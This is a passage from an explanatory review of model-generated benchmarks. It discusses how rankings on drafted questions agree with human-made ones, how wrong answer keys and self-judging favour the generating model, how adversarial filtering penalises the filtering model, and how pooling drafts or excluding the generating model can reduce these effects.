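Generated questions can also differ from real ones in what they ask about. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied this difference for a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents using Google's Gemini Notebook with its default settings. They also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know and collected 322 distinct questions from 89 respondents.

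The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. A student might write "Timetable?", while a generated question asks which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester. The generated questions drew on 165 sources and the students' questions on 53. A quarter of the students' questions with a known source concerned one source, the academic calendar. Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions but only 8% of the generated ones.

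About half of the students' questions had no single source in the collection, usually because they needed personal or current information or were too vague. The generated questions were answerable by design, so they could not test whether the chatbot can identify questions it cannot answer.

Kucia and Gawlik compared three search set-ups on all the generated questions and on the 165 student questions with a known source. Dense search compares embeddings, while hybrid search also matches keywords. ChromaDB and Qdrant are search databases. The table shows how often each set-up returned the right source among its first five results.

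| Search set-up | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A developer would choose hybrid search based on the generated questions, but dense search based on the students' questions. The researchers describe this as an inverted ranking, but the scores of 54.5% and 52.7% on the 165 student questions differ by only three questions (90 versus 87). It is safer to call the three set-ups tied on the students' questions, which makes the fastest one the sensible choice. Hybrid search took eight times as long as the fastest set-up. Keyword matching helped with long questions full of specific terms but not with short ones.

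The students' questions are also a weak test of search. A system that returned the same five popular pages for every question would also have scored 54.5%. Students may have written less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. The study gives stronger evidence that the two sets of questions differ than that either one ranks systems correctly.

### When agreement is easy

Rank agreement depends heavily on how different the systems are. Let p be the chance that a benchmark puts the better of two models ahead. Two independent benchmarks of the same quality then agree on that pair with probability

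p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose one model can answer 80% of all possible questions in a field and another 75%. If their mistakes are independent, a benchmark of 100 questions puts the better one ahead about 80% of the time, and two such benchmarks agree only 68% of the time. With 1,000 questions each, they agree more than 99% of the time. If the weaker model can answer only 40%, even two 100-question benchmarks almost always agree. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, includes a more general analysis, in which expected agreement approaches 1 faster when models are far apart and the scores contain little noise. In large benchmarks, the closest pair of models causes most of the remaining disagreement.

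The correlation between rankings on a model-written benchmark and a human-made one is easier to interpret next to the correlation between two human-made benchmarks on the same systems. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) provides this comparison for sorting documents by subject, a different task from answering questions. The ranking of 24 models on documents written by language models had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on passages from old books and 0.77 with their ranking on library catalogue records. The rankings on the two human-made collections had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. The ranking on model-written documents therefore appears to agree less with the human-made rankings than they do with each other, although with 24 models the difference could be due to chance. When Bommarito removed three weak models, the correlation with the catalogue records fell from 0.77 to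 0.66, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.93.

Recent models that are all fairly strong are harder to rank. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, had AI agents build cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of command-line tasks. The agents could see seven models' scores on the originals and spent up to 16 hours adjusting their tasks to reproduce the ranking. Across the ten models in the final test, the ten substitutes had Spearman correlations with the originals from −0.19 to 0.59. These were practical tasks, not questions about documents, and most of the substitutes had only about 50. But the results are a reason to doubt that a correlation of 0.9 across models of very different sizes would hold among the few leading models that a buyer is likely to compare.

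Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly because both reflect general ability. Majurski and Matuszek generated one benchmark from a review of robotic hand prostheses and another from a survey of contamination in language-model benchmarks. Despite the unrelated subjects, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.97 for open-ended ones. This is at least as high as the pooled agreement between generated and human questions about the same passages. A correlation of 0.91 between MMLU and a benchmark drafted from turbine manuals would therefore show that the turbine benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, but not that it measures knowledge of turbines.

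### Faulty keys and misleading scores

The reference benchmark may itself have faults, such as the questions with more than one correct answer that Balepur and colleagues found in MMLU-Pro. A generated copy with fewer such questions might rank models more accurately but agree less with the original. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out that when two statistical estimates agree, both may be accurate or both may be wrong.

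Rank agreement is also a poor way to find wrong answer keys. Suppose a share e of four-option questions has a randomly chosen wrong option as the key. A model knows the right answer to a share a of the questions and spreads its other answers evenly over the wrong options. Its expected score is

(1 − e)a + e(1 − a) / 3

The expected score rises with a, the share of answers a model knows, as long as fewer than three-quarters of the keys are wrong. If half of them are, a model that knows 90% of the answers scores about 47%, and one that knows 60% scores about 37%. With enough questions, the ranking would be perfect. Real errors are less random than this, and a set with many outdated keys might change the order. But a high coefficient is possible even with many wrong keys, so it can't replace answer review.

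Two benchmarks can rank systems identically but give them different scores. If every model scored 20 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, both coefficients would still be 1. At Warsaw, search found the right page for more than 80% of the generated questions but little more than half of the students' questions, so a developer who looked only at the generated questions would have overestimated how well search worked for students.

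Accurate scores don't guarantee an accurate ranking either. Of the substitutes Zhu and colleagues tested, the one with scores closest to the originals was off by only three percentage points on average, but put just 43% of the model pairs in the right order. The models' original scores on that benchmark were close together, so small errors changed their order.

### The missing test of expert review

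None of these comparisons used experts to filter the generated questions before testing the models. *YourBench* relied on automatic checks, and van Elburg and colleagues deliberately omitted even those. Majurski and Matuszek checked a sample themselves, but only to estimate the error rate. The specialists in the two RAG studies worked on the human-made benchmarks, editing answers to real questions or matching them with the right pages.

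It is hard to predict how expert review would change the rankings. Removing ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys should reduce noise, and removing irrelevant questions could bring a benchmark closer to what people ask. But a smaller benchmark has more random error, and reviewers who prefer clear, simple questions could leave a set on which the best models all score about the same, as happened with TSNBench. Review also would not fill gaps in the drafts. At Warsaw, 7.5% of the students' questions fell in the academic calendar category, but none of the generated questions did.

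A builder could measure how expert checking affects rankings by ranking the same systems on all the drafts, on the drafts that experts accepted, and on two sets of human-written questions about the same documents. The agreement between rankings on the two human-written sets would show how much agreement to expect from the drafted sets. For a fair comparison, the builder would cut all four sets to the same size and include several systems of similar ability.

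## Experiments on whether the generating model is favoured

A model that ranks first on a benchmark it drafted may be the best one tested, or it may have benefited from writing the questions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this benefit by having seven models each write a benchmark and then testing every model on all seven. The models worked from short task descriptions, not source documents, and no experts reviewed the benchmarks, so the figures describe self-bias before any human review.

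### Comparing scores across tests

Some models write easier tests than others, so raw scores on different tests are not comparable. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative performance of M on a test = (score of M) / (average score of the reference models)

A value of 1.10 means that M scored 10% above the average, for example 66% where the average was 60%. Self-bias is then

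self-bias of M = (relative performance on M's own test) − (relative performance on a human-made test)

The human-made tests were MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. The seven models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60% on a test, that is an advantage of about 6 points in mathematics and 3.5 points in language understanding.

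The figures for single models are less reliable than these averages, because some models had probably seen the human-made tests in training. A statistical check found signs of this for two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. A model that has memorised part of MATH gets a high relative score on it, which makes its self-bias look small or negative. The effect cancels in the average because the same seven models were also the reference models.

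Dividing by the average doesn't fully correct for difficulty, either. Suppose a strong model scores 80% on the human-made test and a weak one 60%, so their relative scores are 1.14 and 0.86. The strong model writes a hard test, on which the two models score 60% and 30%, and the weak model writes an easy one, on which they score 95% and 90%. The strong model's relative score on its own test is 1.33, and the weak model's is 0.97. Both have a positive self-bias, of 0.19 and 0.12, although the tests differ only in difficulty. If stronger models tend to write harder tests, some of the measured self-bias could come from the difference in difficulty.

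### Wrong keys, subject matter and wording

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the causes of self-bias by letting a model contribute only one part of a benchmark at a time. To test the effect of wording, they had the model paraphrase human-written questions and kept the answer keys the same. To test the effect of subject matter, they had the model write the questions, which OpenAI's o3-mini then reworded and supplied with keys. To test the effect of wrong keys, they used the model's own answers as the keys to human-written questions. They used o3-mini because human annotators would have been too expensive for so many combinations.

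| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 67% | 0.054 | 80% |
| Subject matter | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Wording | 0.020 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | | 0.068 | |
| Self-bias of the whole benchmark | 0.103 | | 0.058 | |

The shares are percentages of the sum of the three effects. That sum is larger than the self-bias of the whole benchmark, so the effects must overlap. Wrong answer keys clearly have the largest effect. The difficulty problem can't explain this result, because every model was given the same questions in that experiment.

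The experiment may still exaggerate how much wrong keys matter in a real benchmark. The models answered questions that people had written to be difficult, so they probably made more mistakes than when writing keys to their own questions. Ten models averaged 63% on MMLU-Pro in the audit by Balepur and colleagues, whereas o3-mini judged about 88% of the keys in the seven models' own mathematics benchmarks to be correct. The estimate for subject matter also depends on o3-mini's keys. If o3-mini shares some mistakes with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are also OpenAI models, those mistakes could look like an effect of subject matter.

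### How a wrong key helps the model that wrote it

In the turbine item, suppose the generating model learned the 2019 manual in training and marks 15 minutes as the answer. When it later takes the test, it will probably answer 15 minutes again and get a point, while another model that correctly answers 20 minutes gets none.

Let e be the share of items with wrong keys. Assume that two models are equally good and answer a share a of the sound items correctly. On items with a wrong key, the generating model repeats the error with probability r, and the rival gives the same wrong answer with probability s. Their expected scores are

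generating model: (1 − e)a + er

rival: (1 − e)a + es

and the gap between them is

e(r − s)

If 8% of the answer keys are wrong, and the generating model repeats 70% of those errors while its rival repeats 30%, the generating model gains an advantage of 0.08 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, the generating model would be credited with 56 wrong answers and its rival with 24. That gap could easily change the order of two leading models, but it would not hide a difference of ten percentage points.

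The gap depends on both how many keys are wrong and how much the models' mistakes differ. If nearly all models answer that people should change their passwords every month, r and s are both close to 1. The key is wrong and every model's score is too high, but the generating model gains no advantage. A model trained on the generating model's outputs may make many of the same mistakes, and would then share its advantage.

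Some automatic checks increase r. Suppose a second copy of the generating model answers each draft question, and the builder discards the drafts on which the two copies disagree. The wrong answer keys that remain are ones the model gave twice, so it is more likely to give them again when it takes the test. TeleQnA's screening with a second copy of GPT-3.5 carries this risk.

Yuan and colleagues also prove a general result. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question. The chance that the model agrees with a key it wrote itself is the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all answers, and the chance that it agrees with a key from model j is the sum of pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). Averaged over T models, agreement with a model's own keys exceeds agreement with keys from a randomly chosen model by

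(1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

This can't be negative, because every term is a square. It is zero only if all the models give each answer with the same probability.

The result holds on average but not for every model. Suppose model X answers "15 minutes" 60% of the time and "20 minutes" 40% of the time, while model Y always answers "15 minutes". X matches a key it wrote with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, but Y matches X's key with probability 0.60, so Y would do better than X on X's own test. A model benefits from its wrong keys only if it makes the same mistakes consistently.

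### What human review could remove

Yuan and colleagues did not test expert review, so its effect on self-bias has to be inferred from these causes. Reviewing the answers should help most, because it reduces the share of wrong answer keys. If review lowered that share from 8% to 2% and nothing else changed, the 3.2-point gap would shrink to 0.8 points. The share of wrong keys should fall further if experts answer the questions without seeing the drafted keys than if they approve those keys.

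How much r and s would change is harder to predict. Errors that a specialist misses are probably the most plausible ones, and rival models may make many of them too. If they do, the generating model's advantage would shrink faster than the number of wrong answer keys.

Expert filtering probably does less than the use of source documents to keep the choice of topics from favouring the generating model. A specialist can reject a question that no technician needs, but cannot tell from reading a relevant question whether the model is good at that topic. With source documents, the builder can decide how many questions to draw from each chapter. Review also leaves most of the model's wording unchanged. TSNBench's specialists apparently accepted about 80% of the released items as written.

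Even if answer review removed every wrong answer key, self-bias from subject matter and wording could remain. The estimates for these two effects add up to about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding, or about 2.7 and 0.8 percentage points at an average score of 60%. These figures are rough because the two effects may overlap and the models had no documents to work from.

Drafting from documents also changes the kind of mistakes in the answer keys. A model that drafts from a passage is more likely to misread it than to write down a false belief. If the finished test withholds the passage, the model may not repeat the misreading, so r could be low. If the test supplies the passage, the model may misread it the same way again. Self-bias could therefore be larger on a reading test than on a memory test, even if both use the same items.

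### Writing the test and judging the answers

A model can also favour itself on a task without an answer key. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 short texts in each of four languages with little training text: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English. The model that had written a text then scored the three translations from 1 to 6, and the researchers converted the scores into ranks.

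The table shows the average ranks, where lower is better. Ties explain why the averages in each column are below 2.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.52 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues measure the bias as

bias of M = (M's rank on its own benchmark) − (M's average rank on the other models' benchmarks)

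For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55, meaning that Claude ranked its own translations about half a place better than the other two models did. The other two models serve as the standard here, but each is biased towards its own translations, which pushes M down on their benchmarks and can exaggerate the result.

To separate the two roles, the researchers tested each one alone. When the models wrote the texts, an independent scoring program rated the translations. When the models were the judges, they rated translations of texts that people had written.

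| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the test and the bias from judging the outputs compound. All three models showed more bias when they did both than when they only wrote the test, but only Claude showed more than when it only judged. Judging seems to be the larger source of bias, though the comparison is loose because the judging-only experiment used different texts. Judging bias doesn't arise in multiple-choice benchmarks, where a program compares letters, but it could affect a benchmark with short written answers if the generating model also grades them.

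The bias from writing is more relevant to drafted questions. Xu and colleagues trace it to repetitive text. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba contained long strings of repeated words, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a word dozens of times, then left out the repetitions when it translated the text. Gemini handled its faulty texts somewhat better than the other two models handled them.

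More varied texts reduced the bias from writing but did not always remove it. With only the 50 least repetitive of the 200 texts, the bias was −0.17 for Gemini, −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for Claude. With the 50 most repetitive, it was −0.24, −0.30 and −0.21 respectively.

These models write far better English than Aymara. When they wrote the texts in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the combined bias was at most 0.15 in either direction. This is reassuring for benchmarks drafted from English manuals. Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero in a separate experiment with open-ended chatbot prompts, but GPT-4.1's bias was −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba.

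When the models wrote a reference translation together with each text, the independent program scored the translations better. For Bemba texts by Gemini, the average error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that models avoid writing texts they can't translate well. A model that has to supply an answer with every question may similarly avoid questions it can't answer, though the experiment didn't test this.

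### Filters that work against a model

Being used to build a benchmark can also put a model at a disadvantage. Builders who want difficult questions often discard those that a particular model answers correctly, which lowers that model's score on the questions that remain.

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 drafts correctly, and both are right on 45 of them. If the builder discards the drafts A got right, 40 remain. B answers 15 of these correctly, or 37.5%, while A scores zero if it gives the same answers again. Two equally good models then appear 37.5 points apart, more than ten times the gap in the example with wrong keys.

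Discarding only the drafts that both models answered correctly is fairer between A and B, but it can still put both at a disadvantage against other models. It leaves 55 drafts, of which A and B each answer 15 correctly (27%). A third model, C, that also answered 60 of the original drafts correctly might have been right on only 36 of the 45 discarded ones, which would leave it with 24 correct answers and a score of 44%.

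*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) directly tested this effect on older language models by filtering evaluation sets against different models and comparing the resulting rankings. The rankings generally changed with the filtering model. A tested model never rose in the rankings when it and the filtering model came from the same pretrained model. The paper suggests that some of the changes may instead arise because a strong filtering model leaves mostly very hard questions, on which the tested models may do little better than guess.

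*HeurekaBench* shows how hard it is to detect an advantage for the generating model in a finished benchmark. Its questions require AI agents to analyse data from single-cell biology, which studies gene activity in individual cells. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 first tried to answer every draft question without the data. The developers discarded multiple-choice questions that both models answered correctly and open-ended ones on which both scored above 3 out of 5. They later compared seven models, including these two, as planners of an agent's work.

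Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average on the open-ended questions, at 2.58 out of 5, with the next model at 2.08. GPT-4o came last on the multiple-choice questions, with 18%. The filter may have lowered both models' scores, but the results can't show by how much. GPT-4o was an older model, and its low score may also partly reflect strict scoring. Some questions had several correct options, and an answer counted only if it included all of them and no others. GPT-4o had also extracted the findings behind the questions and graded the open-ended answers, which could have helped it.

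*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) filtered out a larger share of questions because two models agreed with the key. The software company Databricks built the benchmark on about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. The developers first removed questions that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1 could answer from memory, which left 246. They classified 113 of these as easy because agents using either model answered them correctly, and kept the other 133 for the Pro version.

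The effect of this last step could be large. Suppose an agent with one of the filtering models answered 150 of the 246 questions correctly, or 61%. Those 150 would include all 113 easy questions, leaving only 37 correct answers on the Pro version, or 28%. An agent with a different model that also answered 150 correctly, but only 90 of the easy ones, would have 60 correct answers on the Pro version, or 45%. The three newer agents in the published comparison used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and averaged 34.1%. The first two models are successors of the filtering models and may share some of their strengths and weaknesses, which would put them at a disadvantage against Gemini. It would be fairer to compare the three agents on all 246 questions.

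The same problem affects GPT-4o-mini on the questions that Schimanski and colleagues filtered for difficulty, and GPT-5 on CombustionQA.

Some builders have worried about the opposite effect, that filtering might help the models involved. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of how safely models handle medical conversations in Japanese, reports no systematic advantage for the five model families used in filtering. Two of them scored below the models from other families. Claude Sonnet 4, which was used in the filtering, scored 9.06, while Claude Opus 4.1, which was not, scored 9.36. This is weak evidence against an advantage, because Opus may be the safer model anyway. The comparison also concerns safe behaviour, so it is little evidence about questions with factual answer keys.

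### Pooling drafts from several models

The usual remedy for self-bias is to divide the drafting among several models, as Debnath and colleagues did for TSNBench. If a model has an advantage of 3.2 points on its own items and wrote a third of the benchmark, its advantage on the whole benchmark is about 1.1 points. The other two generating models gain similar advantages, so the effects largely cancel when the three are compared. A model that wrote none of the items would still have a disadvantage of about a point against all three.

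Yuan and colleagues combined pooling with three changes to the items. To broaden the subject matter, each model merged the topic lists proposed by all the models into one. A randomly chosen model then paraphrased each question, which the researchers call cross-paraphrasing. Each model was also given the other models' answers and reasoning, and then chose the correct answer for the key again.

The table shows the results for one method of generating questions. The last column is the Pearson correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made benchmarks, averaged over the three subjects.

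| Method | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding | Self-bias, common sense | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generating model | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.71 |
| Merged topic lists | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.71 |
| Cross-paraphrasing | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.71 |
| Rechecked keys | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.73 |
| All three changes | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 | 0.74 |
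| All three, then equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.83 |
| All three, then weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.86 |

Pooling accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias. The three changes together reduced it by only 15% to 36%. Rechecking the keys reduced it by just 8% in mathematics, which is surprising if wrong keys cause two-thirds of the bias. Rechecking probably corrected few of them. As judged by o3-mini, the share of correct keys in mathematics rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell slightly. The generating model also made the final decision on its own keys. The small effect therefore doesn't show that a competent human review would achieve little.

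A benchmark with almost no self-bias can still have many wrong answer keys. After all the changes, about 11% of the mathematics keys were still wrong, but no single model benefited much from them. Pooling makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the items more accurate, so it can't replace answer review.

Weighted pooling takes more items from the benchmarks that agree best with the others. It first gives each model's benchmark the same weight and calculates every model's average relative performance. It then reweights each benchmark by how closely its results correlate with those averages, and repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing. The procedure needs no human-made benchmark. However, benchmarks may agree because they share errors. If two of three generating models belong to the same family and make the same mistakes, the third could get a low weight even if its answer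 keys are better.

With three generating models, weighting barely changed self-bias, which was 0.031 with equal pooling and 0.030 with weighted pooling, because three benchmarks provide too little information to estimate good weights. With seven models, self-bias was 0.008 with equal pooling and 0.005 with weighted pooling. A benchmark builder with three generating models might as well take the same number of items from each, and adding a fourth model would help more than adjusting the weights.

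Increasing the number of items per topic from 50 to 200 left self-bias under equal pooling unchanged at 0.021. Adding items alone reduces random error but not self-bias, because the generating models have the same advantages on the new items.

The complete procedure raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833 across two ways of generating questions, and increased model usage by about 30%. Some of the tested models had probably seen the human-made benchmarks, so a higher correlation doesn't always mean a more accurate ranking. The experiments also didn't use source documents, and merging topic lists would probably matter less when models draft from the same manual, because they already share a subject.

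### Reporting scores by generating model

A benchmark with several generating models also allows a simple test for self-bias if the builder records which model drafted each item. For two models, A and B, that each drafted some of the items,

average advantage = [(A's lead over B on A's items) − (A's lead over B on B's items)] / 2

Suppose models A and B each draft a set of items. A scores 88% and B 84% on A's items, while A scores 85% and B 87% on B's. A leads by 4 points on its own items and B leads by 2 on its own, so the average advantage is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 points. Differences in the models' overall ability and in the difficulty of the two sets cancel out, at least approximately. Both models must draft from similar documents, or a difference in subject could look like self-bias.

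TSNBench's drafting would suit this test because each paper went to one of three models in turn. If the 939 released items were divided equally, each model would have about 313. If only one of two compared models answered correctly on a tenth of the items, the estimate of the generating model's advantage would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 points. The test could detect an advantage of 5 points but would often miss one of 2. Builders could run the same calculation on the drafts before and after expert review to measure directly how much self-bias the experts remove.

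### Leaving the generating model out of the ranking

The simplest remedy is to draft with a model that nobody needs to rank. Xu and colleagues tried something similar, using their three leading models to rank three weaker open models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B, on translation from Bemba. All three leading models produced the same order, with average ranks of about 1.1 for Gemma, 1.6 to 1.7 for Mistral and 2.3 to 2.6 for Qwen. The open models differed enough that small biases didn't affect the order, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for models with similar performance.

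Excluding the generating model is a serious loss if it is one of the best available, because buyers will want to know its score. The builder can still publish that score separately and note how the model was involved. Drafting with an older or less prominent model avoids the problem. The questions need not be much worse, since the best generating model in Majurski and Matuszek's comparison was not the most capable one.

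Excluding the generating model from the ranking doesn't correct wrong answers in the key, which can still favour models that make the same mistakes, including newer versions of the generating model. A model that filtered the questions for difficulty should also be excluded, or ranked on the unfiltered set, which still includes the questions it answered correctly.
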